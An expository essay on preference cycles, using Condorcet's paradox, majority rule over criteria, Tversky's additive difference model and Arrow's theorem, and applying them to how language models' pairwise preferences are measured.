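# Preference cycles as evidence of several evaluation criteria inside one agent

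## What a preference cycle is and what it might reveal

An agent has a preference cycle when it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. Researchers have reported such cycles in people, animals and, more recently, language models. Cycles attract attention because the standard theory of choice excludes them, and because majority voting can produce them even when every voter has a consistent ranking. Several writers have extended the point about voting to single agents, suggesting that a person or machine with cyclic preferences may be judging the options by several conflicting criteria. Many other things can also produce cycles, which limits how strongly a cycle supports this explanation.

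### Preference, transitivity and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "agent S prefers X to Y". Experimenters observe an agent's choices, not the evaluation itself. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences through choices and dropping the mental part, but most economists did not follow him. If preferences are evaluations, seeing an agent choose in a circle does not directly show that it judges by several criteria, because that is a claim about the evaluations behind its choices.

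Preferences are transitive when anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A cycle violates transitivity because the agent prefers C to A instead. Indifference can also be intransitive, even without a cycle of strict preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Experimenters mostly make subjects choose one option from every pair, so subjects cannot express indifference. In those experiments, "intransitivity" and "preference cycle" mean the same thing.

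Forced choice also makes cycles easy to look for, because any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026, *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*). Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Statisticians therefore treat three-option cycles, or "circular triads", as the smallest unit of inconsistency.

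Economists summarise consistent preferences with a utility function u, which gives each option one number, so that the agent prefers A to B exactly when u(A) > u(B). A cycle would require

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

which makes u(A) larger than itself. No choice of numbers gets around this. The argument excludes every theory in which the agent attaches one fixed score to each option and always takes the higher. It leaves open a fixed score with occasional errors, and also scores that change between one choice and the next.

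Preference cycles have a bad reputation in decision theory largely because of the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) opens with the example of a professor who has cyclic preferences over three job contracts. The professor pays a dean $20 for each of three swaps and ends up with the original contract and $60 less. An agent who knows the whole series of offers in advance can escape this simple version by refusing a swap, but Gustafsson constructs others that work even against agents with foresight.

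### From a group of voters to one agent

The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published the voting result in 1785. Its smallest form needs three voters.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each pairwise vote goes two to one, and together the three results form a cycle. The majorities need not be equal. In Condorcet's own example, translated in Barnett's *The French Connection*, 60 voters preferred A to B by 33 to 27, B to C by 42 to 18, and C to A by 35 to 25.

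The rankings that produce a cycle need not belong to different people. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that one person who judges by many criteria should be expected to have cyclic preferences. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019) make the same point in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?* about one person comparing the attributes of risky prospects. The analogy between a divided mind and a divided city goes back to Plato.

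Take three flats, scored from 1 to 3 on price, size and location, with 3 the best.

| Option | Criterion 1 (price) | Criterion 2 (size) | Criterion 3 (location) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

A criterion here is one respect in which the agent evaluates the options, and each criterion taken alone ranks them consistently. From best to worst, the agent ranks the flats C, B, A on price; B, A, C on size; and A, C, B on location. These are the rankings of Condorcet's three voters with the letters A and C exchanged. B is better than A on price and size, C is better than B on price and location, and A is better than C on size and location. An agent that picks whichever flat is better on more criteria, a procedure known as majority rule over criteria, will therefore choose B over A, C over B and A over C, which is a preference cycle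 even though each criterion is consistent.

The analogy is weakest at the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns the verdicts of several criteria into one choice. Majority rule makes sense for voters because each has an equal claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people seldom combine general aspects of a decision this way, since it requires them to value all the aspects equally. Majority rule also ignores how much better one option is than another on each criterion. If flat C were nearly free and its price score rose from 3 to 300, majority rule would still pick A over C, two criteria to one. An agent that added up the scores would choose C, and with the original scores it would rate all three flats equally, at 6. Having several criteria is therefore not enough to produce a cycle, and adding scores with fixed weights never produces one.

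A well-known philosophical example adds a further complication. George Schumm imagined three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The chooser prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison finds the other two colours equally attractive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the example's similarity to Condorcet's paradox, but the similarity is only partial. Among the red balls, the chooser prefers the first to the second, yet finds the third exactly as attractive as each of them. No set of scores fits that pattern unless the chooser overlooks small differences. Schumm's cycle therefore involves a failure of discrimination within each attribute as well as three separate attributes, and it depends heavily on that failure.

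### The inference and its rivals

The inference examined here goes in the reverse direction, from an observed cycle to several criteria inside the agent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) draw a version of it for language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They propose that a model's cycles come from several hidden orderings, each consistent in itself, whereas earlier work had assumed one ordering with noise. They mean only that the model behaves "as if" its choices came from such orderings, and make no claim about its internal mechanism.

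At least five other explanations compete with majority rule over criteria:

- Noise: the agent has one consistent ranking and sometimes chooses against it by mistake.
- Shifting rankings: each choice follows one consistent ranking, but the agent draws that ranking at random from several, so different choices in the same cycle follow different rankings.
- Limited attention: the agent neglects some of the information about the options, and which information it neglects depends on the pair in front of it.
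- A single comparative evaluator: the agent scores pairs of options directly, with a function v(x, y) = −v(y, x), and never gives an option a score of its own.
- Elicitation artifacts: the cycle comes from how the experimenter puts the question, for example from the order or the labels of the options.

Gustafsson mentions a gambler who prefers whichever of two dice is more likely to win. With specially numbered dice, the first beats the second more often than not, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, so the gambler's preferences form a cycle even though the gambler has a single aim. Machine-learning researchers deliberately build evaluators that can have cyclic preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) contrasts two models for evaluating a language model's responses. The usual reward model gives each response one score and cannot capture cycles well, while the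 other model scores two responses jointly and can.

A cycle can also come from an even simpler elicitation artifact. An agent with no preferences that always picks the option listed first will produce a cycle when shown the pairs "A or B", "B or C" and "C or A". This is why Chawla and colleagues present every pair in both orders, under four wordings of the question and with random labels.

Shifting rankings are hard to distinguish from several criteria, since both accounts put several rankings inside one agent. Chawla and colleagues fit a statistical model of shifting rankings, in which the agent picks one hidden ordering at random for each comparison and chooses by it, with some noise. Under majority rule, all the criteria affect every choice. The two accounts predict different results when someone repeats the question.

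### How often chance produces a cycle

If an agent flips a fair coin to choose within each of the three pairs, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely patterns of answers. Six match the six possible rankings of three options, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction, so coin-flip choices form a cycle 25 percent of the time. Barnett reports that Condorcet made the same count for three candidates and found that two of the eight possible sets of results were contradictory.

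An agent with a real ranking and some noise cycles less often than that. Say it picks the better option with probability p in every pair, independently. A cycle in one direction takes two correct choices and one mistake, and a cycle in the other takes two mistakes and one correct choice, so the total probability is

p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

An agent that errs once in ten choices will cycle in 9 percent of triples, and one that errs once in five will cycle in 16 percent. The rate peaks at 25 percent, when the agent errs half the time and its choices no longer depend on its ranking.

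The three flats show how much, or how little, one observed cycle is worth. Put each pair to the agent once.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of any cycle | Chance of the cycle B over A, C over B, A over C |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule over the three criteria | 100% | 100% |
| One criterion, drawn at random for each choice | 33% | 30% |
| Adds the scores and flips a coin for ties | 25% | 12.5% |

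Seeing a cycle in either direction favours majority rule over coin-flipped ties by only four to one. If the experimenter knew the scores and predicted the direction beforehand, the ratio rises to eight to one. Against an agent that draws a criterion at random, even the predicted cycle favours majority rule by little more than three to one. Repeating the three comparisons gives much stronger evidence, because only a majority-rule agent gives the same answers every time.

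With three options, the only triple can be a cycle, but in a larger set the triples cannot all be cycles at once. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula for the maximum number of circular triads. By that formula, at most 5,200 of the 19,600 triples among 50 options can be cycles, or 26.5 percent, whatever rule the agent follows. A cycle rate near a quarter in such a study is thus close to the highest possible, and the rate alone can hardly distinguish an agent that cycles systematically from one that chooses at random. Because the maximum depends on the number of options, researchers often report the coefficient of consistency, introduced by the statisticians Kendall and Smith, which is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as the number of options allows.

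The absence of cycles within a run also doesn't show that an agent's preferences are stable. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that draws a new random ranking for each run and uses it to answer every pair. It never cycles within a run, but its rankings from different runs are unrelated. Conversely, an agent could repeat the same cycle in every run. Consistency within a run and stability between runs are therefore separate properties, and a search for cycles within a run measures only the first.

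### Why the inference matters for AI

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of responses and the model learns to produce the ones they favour. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* explains that the standard method assumes these comparisons reflect a single reward score for each response. Researchers who measure a finished model's preferences often make the same assumption and report a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues warn that this can average over several coherent orderings, and that users might differ in which of them they endorse. Each user gets one sampled answer, so if that answer can come from any of several orderings, the average may look stable while individual conversations differ considerably.

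The right response to a cycle also depends on its cause. More samples will average out noise, and a better questionnaire will remove an artifact of how the preferences were elicited. Neither would help if the system has several competing drives, and averaging could hide those drives. Cycles can have practical consequences. Pokharel and colleagues tested language models as judges of who should get housing support or emergency care first. They point out that when the judgments contain many cycles, a person's place in the queue depends on how the ranking method breaks them.

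A system with several drives could also be harder to predict than one that pursues a single goal by giving each option one fixed score. If a fixed-score agent picks A over B and B over C, we can predict that it will pick A over C. We can't infer this for a majority-rule agent, and its final choice can depend on the order of the offers. Suppose such an agent compares two of the three flats, then compares the winner with the third. If it starts with A and B, it picks B and then gives it up for C. If it starts with B and C, it ends with A, and if it starts with A and C, it ends with B. The flat offered last wins every time, so whoever sets the order can determine which flat the agent chooses.

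## Majority rule over several criteria

Majority rule over criteria counts every advantage once, however large it is. For the three flats scored on price, size and location, this table shows how large each advantage is and the resulting choice.

| Pair | Price | Size | Location | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B by 1 | B by 1 | A by 2 | B, two to one |
| A or C | C by 2 | A by 1 | A by 1 | A, two to one |
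| B or C | C by 1 | B by 2 | C by 1 | C, two to one |

In every row, the winner is ahead by one point on each of two criteria, and the loser is ahead by two points on the third. Adding up the points would give a tie, but under majority rule the winner prevails by two criteria to one, and these wins form the cycle.

In symbols, a majority-rule agent picks x over y when

sign(x₁ − y₁) + sign(x₂ − y₂) + … > 0,

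where "sign" turns any positive difference into +1 and any negative one into −1. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, place this rule in a larger family, in which the agent evaluates the difference on each dimension separately and then adds up the evaluations. Under majority rule the evaluations are not proportional to the differences. On price, B beats A by one point and C beats B by one point, and each advantage counts as one vote. C beats A by two points, and that also counts as one vote. Had it counted as two, A and C would have tied.

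Cycles can still occur when a larger majority is required, but they must be longer. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine someone who picks an option whenever it ranks higher on at least eleven of twelve dimensions, and point out that this rule can produce a cycle among twelve options. For example, the first criterion could rank the options in order from 1 to 12, and each later criterion could move the previous one's top option to the bottom. Option 1 then beats option 2 on every criterion but the second, option 2 beats option 3 on every criterion but the third, and so on, until option 12 beats option 1 on every criterion but the first. Each criterion ranks the options consistently, so it must go against at least one step of any cycle. The rule allows only one criterion to go against each step, so a cycle needs at least twelve steps. In most pairs, neither option ranks higher on the eleven criteria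 required, so the long cycle need not contain a cycle of three.

### May's marriage candidates

In 1954 May asked 62 college students to choose among three hypothetical marriage partners.

| Candidate | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

A is better than B on intelligence and wealth, B is better than C on intelligence and looks, and C is better than A on looks and wealth. Majority rule therefore predicts the cycle A over B, B over C, and C over A. Bar-Hillel and Margalit report that 17 of the 62 students had cyclic preferences, all in that direction. May took this as evidence that those students were using majority rule.

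The direction of the cycles is much stronger evidence than their number, since 62 students flipping coins would produce 15 or 16 cycles on average. If each cycle were equally likely to go either way, all 17 would go the same way about once in 65,000 experiments.

But shifting rankings also predict the direction of the cycles. Suppose each student picked one criterion at random for each choice, using intelligence half the time and looks and wealth a quarter of the time each. Among 62 such students, we would expect about 17 cycles in May's direction, 2 in the other direction, and 17 consistent rankings from most to least intelligent. May observed 17, 0 and 21. Shifting rankings fit these results about as well as majority rule does, and they also account for many of the students who didn't cycle. Both explanations involve several criteria, so the experiment is stronger evidence for May's view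 that the students used several criteria than for his view that they combined them by majority rule.

May concluded from such results that in many economic situations utility theory can't represent people's preferences even approximately, whether utilities measure how strong preferences are or only how they are ranked.

His own experiment is hardly strong enough evidence for that. The choices were hypothetical, Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe the study as rather informal, and 45 of the 62 students ranked the candidates consistently. Bar-Hillel and Margalit suggest that these students either let one dimension override the others or traded advantages on one dimension against disadvantages on another. They add that people who notice they are in a cycle become more inclined to make such trade-offs. A cycle produced by counting criteria may therefore disappear once the chooser notices it.

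### Whether people count winning attributes

People are most tempted to count criteria when they have little else to go on. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe a novice who wants to buy a computer and consults several consumer magazines. The novice knows how each magazine ranks the models, but not how much better one model is than another, so following the majority of magazines is reasonable, though it can lead to a cycle. Someone comparing jobs on a dozen equally important dimensions is in a similar position if they can only rank the jobs on each one.

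Psychologists have looked more directly for evidence that people choose by counting the attributes that favor each option. Russo and Dosher (1983) inferred people's strategies from where they looked while choosing between two options. Their subjects mostly compared the options one attribute at a time instead of assessing each option as a whole. Even with simple gambles, where valuing an option means combining its probability and payoff, they compared by attribute as often as they assessed whole options. Russo and Dosher called the counting rule "majority of confirming dimensions". Bockenholt explains that this rule uses the direction of each difference and not its size. Zhang, Hsee and Xiao (2006) also reported evidence that individuals use majority rule.

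Under majority rule, a person compares options one attribute at a time, then chooses the option that wins on more attributes. Mezzadri and Woodford note that many studies of choice fit attribute-wise comparison better than a process that first gives each option its own value. But this evidence supports only the first step. A person could compare prices, then sizes, then locations, add up the differences, and make the same choice as someone who added the scores for each flat. Such a person would never cycle. Eye movements can show which numbers people compare, but to show that people count wins, an experimenter has to change the size of an advantage and find that the choice stays the same.

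People may also stop counting before they have compared every attribute. Bockenholt describes a model in which the chooser goes through the attributes, accumulating evidence, and stops once one option's lead reaches a threshold. If the threshold is low, the choice may rest on one or two attributes, while a high threshold makes the chooser consider most or all of them. Majority counting is the version of this model in which every difference counts equally. If people set different thresholds, some will seem to follow majority rule and others will seem to care about only one attribute, as May's students did.

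### The Steinhaus–Trybula paradox

Majority voting can also arise inside a comparison of two gambles. In 1959 Steinhaus and Trybula showed that the relation "more likely to give the larger outcome" is not always transitive. This happens with the gambler's specially numbered dice, and it can happen when an engineer compares the strength of randomly selected steel bars, which was one of Steinhaus and Trybula's applications.

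Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, retell an example that Butler and Blavatskyy proposed, with three investment portfolios whose returns are independent.

| Portfolio | Possible returns |
|---|---|
| A | $4 million with probability 2/3, $1 million with probability 1/3 |
| B | $3 million for certain |
| C | $5 million with probability 1/3, $2 million with probability 2/3 |

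A does better than B whenever A returns $4 million, which has probability 2/3. B does better than C whenever C returns $2 million, which also has probability 2/3. C does better than A whenever C returns $5 million, or when C returns $2 million and A returns $1 million. The total probability is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3) = 5/9. Anyone who always chooses the portfolio that is more likely to do better will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

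This is Condorcet's paradox with possible futures in place of voters. In millions of dollars, A's returns can be written as three equally likely amounts, 4, 4 and 1, B's as 3, 3 and 3, and C's as 5, 2 and 2. These combine into 27 equally likely futures, each giving a ranking of the three portfolios. A beats B in 18 of them, B beats C in 18, and C beats A in 15. As with the flats, the rule ignores how much one option wins by. All three portfolios have an average return of $3 million. If C's top return rose from $5 million to $50 million, its average would be $18 million, and the chooser would still take B over C.

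When the gambles are independent, these cycles cannot be quite as strong as cycles among voters. With three voters, each option in the cycle can beat the next with two-thirds support. Steinhaus and Trybula proved that with three independent gambles, the smallest of the three winning chances cannot exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8 percent.

Butler and Blavatskyy argue from such cases that intransitive choices can be justified. In their example, a fund manager offers a reward for picking the portfolio that outperforms the alternative. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, and relies on transitivity to pick A over C without checking, will win only four times in nine. Butler and Pogrebna later used the paradox as a guide to designing lotteries over which students' preferences might cycle.

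The argument is sound for contests between two portfolios, but it depends on holding the contests separately. If all three portfolios compete at once, A comes first with probability 4/9, C with probability 3/9 and B with probability 2/9, so A is the best choice. The cycle arises because beating B and beating C are different goals, so the chooser's goal changes with the alternative on offer. Bar-Hillel and Margalit make a related point about competitive choices, in which an option's value depends on the option the chooser rejects. They conclude that the usual money-pump argument does not apply to such choices.

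The portfolios are a difficult case for the inference from cycles to several criteria. The mathematics is the same as for a vote, with possible futures in place of voters, but the chooser cares about only one thing in each future. If we counted every possible future as a criterion, anyone who considers more than one outcome of a gamble would have several criteria, and we would learn almost nothing about a person's values from the claim that they have several.

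### When majority rule does not cycle

With two criteria, majority rule can't produce a cycle by itself. To beat another option, an option must be at least as good on both criteria and better on at least one. So if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. When the two criteria disagree, the vote is tied and majority rule doesn't rank the two options.

This result is less useful in experiments that force a choice, because the agent has to break ties somehow. Suppose A is better than B on both criteria, while C ties with each of them, winning on one criterion and losing on the other. If the agent flips a coin for each tie, the coin flips will produce a cycle a quarter of the time, whereas it will never cycle if it always settles ties by the more important criterion.

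Majority rule over three or more criteria may also produce no cycle. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described the best-known condition that prevents one, which is that the rankings are single-peaked. This means that we can arrange the options along a line so that each criterion ranks one option highest and ranks the others lower the further they lie from it on either side. Black showed that majority rule is transitive when the number of such rankings is odd and none of them contains ties.

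With three options, the rankings are single-peaked if at least one option never comes last on any criterion, because that option can go in the middle of the line. This prevents a cycle, since a cycle requires each option to come last on some criterion. If most criteria favour A over B and most favour B over C, the two majorities share at least one criterion, which ranks A over B over C and so puts C last. The same reasoning applied to the other links in the cycle shows that A and B must also each come last on some criterion. The flats meet this requirement, since A is worst on price, B on location and C on size. Anyone who explains a cycle of three by majority rule must therefore be able to name, for each option, a criterion on which it comes last.

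### Language models ranked by majority

Researchers usually have to guess an agent's criteria, but those used in AI benchmarks are recorded. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) applied majority rule to measurements of language models on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Three older models had the following results on formal logic.

| Model | Accuracy | Time | Length of answer |
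|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 seconds | 1.17 bytes |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 seconds | 2.00 bytes |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 seconds | 1.00 bytes |

Higher accuracy is better, and so are shorter times and answers. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. GPT-3.5 wins the last comparison by two criteria to one, even though it is only 0.08 seconds faster and 0.17 bytes shorter, while GPT-4 is 25 points more accurate.

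Criteria can disagree about the best option without producing a cycle. In another subject, human aging, two versions of GPT-4 and one of GPT-3.5 each come first on one of the same three metrics, yet majority rule ranks them consistently. The older GPT-4 is never last, so the rankings are single-peaked, and it beats each of the other models on two of the three metrics.

Cycles look more or less common depending on how one counts them. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched many combinations of models and metrics. In a separate analysis of nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and metrics, majority rule gave a transitive result 93.65 percent of the time. It never produced a cycle with three measures of accuracy, which nearly always agree, but about 19 percent of its results were intransitive with one measure of accuracy and two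 of efficiency.

The number of options also matters. With three metrics, 98 percent of the results were transitive for sets of three models, but only 80 percent were for the set of nine. An agent that follows majority rule over conflicting criteria could therefore show no cycle in a small experiment, so the absence of a cycle is weak evidence against the rule. Even when a cycle appears, it gives little information about which criteria the agent uses, since McGarvey's theorem shows that majority rule with enough criteria can reproduce any pattern of pairwise choices.

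Majority rule ignores how large the differences between options are, so small measurement errors can also change its result. Gordienko and colleagues tested whether small changes in the models' running times could alter the ranking in cases where it was transitive. Changes of up to 1 percent could alter the ranking in about 4 percent of these cases, and changes of up to 10 percent could in about a third. An agent that uses majority rule and perceives its criteria with some noise will therefore sometimes choose differently between the same two options, especially when they are nearly equal on a criterion that decides the vote.

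## Weighted sums, and which ways of combining criteria can produce cycles

Majority rule can cycle because it discards the size of each advantage. A weighted sum keeps the sizes and never cycles, however many criteria go into it. Suppose an agent scores each option x on n criteria, multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

This gives each option one number, so it is a utility function, and an agent that always picks the higher number cannot cycle.

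The same result also follows from the differences between options, which makes it easier to see how other rules go wrong. On any single criterion i, the differences around a cycle cancel out:

(Aᵢ − Bᵢ) + (Bᵢ − Cᵢ) + (Cᵢ − Aᵢ) = 0.

The three margins on each criterion still cancel after the agent multiplies them by that criterion's fixed weight and adds up the criteria. The three overall margins therefore sum to zero, but in a cycle all three would have to be positive.

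An agent also avoids cycles if it multiplies its criteria together or judges each option by its worst score. The same is true if it ranks its criteria in strict priority, like someone who always chooses between flats by price and considers size only when the prices are exactly equal.

An agent that adds up forty criteria with fixed weights ranks options as consistently as an agent with one criterion. So if an agent's preferences never cycle, that is no evidence that it has one criterion rather than a weighted sum of several.

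### Tversky's additive difference model

Weighted sums and majority rule both belong to the family of rules already mentioned, in which the agent evaluates each difference separately and adds up the evaluations. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this the additive difference model and worked out when it produces cycles. In this model, the agent prefers x to y when

f₁(x₁ − y₁) + f₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ − yₙ) > 0.

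Each function fᵢ determines how much a difference on criterion i contributes to the choice. Tversky assumed that these functions are continuous and increasing, and that fᵢ(−d) = −fᵢ(d), so an advantage of a given size counts equally whether x or y has it. The model is a weighted sum if every fᵢ multiplies the difference by a fixed weight, and majority rule if every fᵢ keeps only the sign of the difference. Majority rule is a limiting case, because the sign function jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else.

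Tversky proved that the answer depends on the number of criteria:

- With one criterion, choices are always transitive.
- With two, they are transitive only if f₁ and f₂ are the same function apart from a change of units.
- With three or more, they are transitive only if every fᵢ is linear, which makes the model a weighted sum.

The third result has a short proof when all the criteria share one function f. Let y be better than x by a on the first criterion and worse by a on the third, so that x and y tie. Let z be better than y by b on the second criterion and worse by b on the third, so that y and z tie as well. Compared with x, z is then better by a on the first criterion, better by b on the second and worse by a + b on the third. Transitivity requires x and z to tie, which means that

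f(a) + f(b) = f(a + b).

Among continuous functions, only linear ones have this property for all a and b. If instead f(a) + f(b) is larger than f(a + b) for some a and b, then z beats x. If we now make x very slightly better and z very slightly worse, x beats y, y beats z, and z still beats x. This argument fails with only two criteria, because the first step trades a for a, the second trades b for b, and the combined trade of a + b for a + b is a tie whatever f is.

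For example, in every pair of the three flats, one flat has two advantages of one point each and the other has a single advantage of two points. If f(d) = dᵖ for positive differences, the two small advantages count for 2 in total whatever p is, while the large one counts for 2ᵖ.

| p | What the two-point advantage counts for | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (nearly majority rule) | Just over 1 | B over A, C over B, A over C |
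| 0.5 | 1.41 | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| 1 (plain sum) | 2 | Three ties |
| 2 | 4 | A over B, B over C, C over A |

Any p other than 1 produces a cycle. An agent with p below 1 plays down large differences and cycles in the same direction as majority rule, while one with p above 1 exaggerates them and cycles in the opposite direction. If we know the scores, the direction of a cycle gives some information about how the agent combines its criteria.

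These flats are a special case, though, because their scores add up to the same total. Tversky's theorem guarantees only that a nonlinear rule produces a cycle among some of the possible options. If flat C's price score rises from 3 to 3.5, an agent with p = 0.9 ranks the flats consistently as C, B, A, and only agents with p below about 0.76 still cycle. An agent whose functions are only slightly curved will cycle only among options that it values almost equally. Tversky warned that finding such cycles without knowing the form of the functions "might be very difficult indeed".

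A curve can produce cycles only if it applies to the difference between two options. Regret theory, an account of choice under risk, applies such a curve to differences between outcomes. A curve on size itself cannot produce cycles. For many people, ten extra square metres are worth more in a small flat than in a large one, but this curve applies before any comparison, so each flat still gets one number.

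Tversky also noted that most earlier explanations of cycles assumed that people switch from one dimension to another and ignore some of the information. In his model, the agent can use everything it knows about both options and still cycle.

A curve can also enter when someone combines comparisons instead of scores, because the probability that one response beats another is usually a curved function of the difference in quality. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that judge pairs of responses on several objectives, and it names "scalarizing multiple objectives into a single metric" as one source of cycles. This need not contradict the proof about weighted sums, because the judges supply these probabilities for each objective instead of scores.

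Suppose the three flats are judged in this way, with the common logistic formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ) giving the chance that a lead of d points wins. A one-point lead then wins 73 percent of the time and a two-point lead 88 percent. Flat B's chances against A are 73, 73 and 12 percent on the three criteria, an average of about 53 percent. C has the same average against B, and so does A against C. Averaging with equal, fixed weights therefore produces the majority-rule cycle, even though each criterion is perfectly consistent. This can't fully explain the judges' cycles, because Zhang and colleagues found that judging each objective separately reduced the cycles but didn't eliminate them.

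### Small differences that add up

For his experiments, Tversky used a simpler rule, the lexicographic semiorder. The agent decides by its most important criterion, unless the difference there is too small to matter, and then it decides by the next one. His example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are unreliable. The employer treats applicants within three IQ points of each other as equally intelligent and hires the more experienced one, which is a sensible policy but can produce a cycle.

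Tversky built five gambles to bring such cycles out.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Neighbouring gambles differ by only 1/24 in the chance of winning, or about four percentage points. Someone who ignores this difference compares only the prizes and chooses a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e. Between a and e, these differences add up to 4/24, which is harder to ignore, so the same person chooses e over a. Tversky made the small differences easy to ignore by printing the prizes as numbers but showing the chances only as the black part of a disc. Several students he had selected for showing signs of this pattern went on to produce it repeatedly.

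The number of cycles the rule produces depends on the threshold. If the agent ignores differences of up to 1/24, three of the ten possible triples of gambles are cycles. At 2/24, five triples are cycles, the most possible with five options, and at 3/24 the number falls back to three. An agent that ignores differences of up to 4/24 always takes the larger prize and never cycles. An experimenter who spaces the options badly could therefore fail to detect the rule.

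Tversky thought people also do this outside the laboratory. He describes a car buyer who starts with the simplest model at $2,089. Power steering brings the price to $2,167, and the extra seems negligible. So does $47 for a radio, and then $64 for power brakes. The buyer keeps adding accessories until the car is fully equipped at $2,593, and may then prefer the simplest model after all, because the accessories together aren't worth the extra $504.

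Two criteria are enough to produce these cycles, whereas cycles under majority rule require at least three. This agrees with Tversky's theorem, under which two criteria keep choices transitive only if their functions have the same shape. Here the function for the more important criterion is flat around zero and then jumps, while the other function has no flat part.

### Weights that depend on the pair

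Each of these rules is equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights change from pair to pair. A contribution f(d) equals the difference d multiplied by a weight of f(d)/d. Under majority rule, for example, the weight is 1 divided by the size of the difference, so each point of a two-point lead counts half as much as a one-point lead. When the weights change, the weighted differences around a cycle no longer have to cancel out.

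Small changes in the weights are enough if the options are close. Suppose an agent weighs price, size and location equally but gives 1 percent extra weight to whichever criterion separates the two flats most. In each pair, the two-point advantage now counts for 2.02 and the two one-point advantages together count for 2, so the agent chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. If flat C's price score is 3.5 instead of 3, the weights have to change more, and the agent must cut the weight of the largest difference by more than 20 percent to produce the majority-rule cycle.

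In *Sources of Transitivity*, Muñoz retells an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. Temkin could choose no fireplace, a moderately comfortable one for $800, or a very comfortable one for $1,100. The better fireplace seemed worth the extra $300, and the cheaper one seemed worth $800, but $1,100 seemed too much for any amount of fireside comfort. Muñoz interprets this to mean that a large difference in cost is decisive, while comfort can decide when the difference in cost is small.

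Temkin thinks transitivity fails in such cases because an option's value can depend on what it is compared with. Muñoz replies that the values can stay fixed if they have several dimensions and the agent combines them by some rule other than addition. But he concedes in a footnote that whenever several fixed dimensions produce a cycle, a single number per option can produce the same cycle if that number changes with the comparison. So even a perfectly repeatable cycle shows only that the agent isn't comparing fixed numbers, one for each option, which isn't enough to infer several criteria.

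A cycle that appears once may not show that the weights depend on the pair being compared, because they could have changed over time instead. Tversky notes that the car buyer in his example may have changed their mind about the accessories while shopping. The experimenter has to repeat the same choices to find out which happened.

### Arrow's theorem inside one agent

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any rule for combining rankings could avoid the defects of majority rule. His theorem concerns voters, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* describes how several writers have put criteria in their place. For a single agent, the conditions are:

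- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings by the criteria.
- The result is always a consistent ranking, possibly with ties.
- If every criterion favours A over B, the agent prefers A to B.
- The agent's preference between A and B depends only on how the criteria rank A and B, and not on where they place C.
- No criterion is a "dictator", meaning one whose preferences the agent follows whatever the other criteria favour.

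Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority rule over three criteria fails only the second condition.

May took the theorem as a reason to expect cycles in anyone whose criteria conflict. The theorem doesn't establish that much, because the agent could give up a different condition, for instance by letting one criterion dominate. List's *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* shows that Arrow-type conditions lead to such dominance when preferences have several dimensions, even if people's preferences are single-peaked within each one. The agent could also give each option points for its place in every ranking and add them up, as the Borda count does in elections. Then the choice between A and B can depend on where C ranks, but the agent never cycles when the set of options is fixed.

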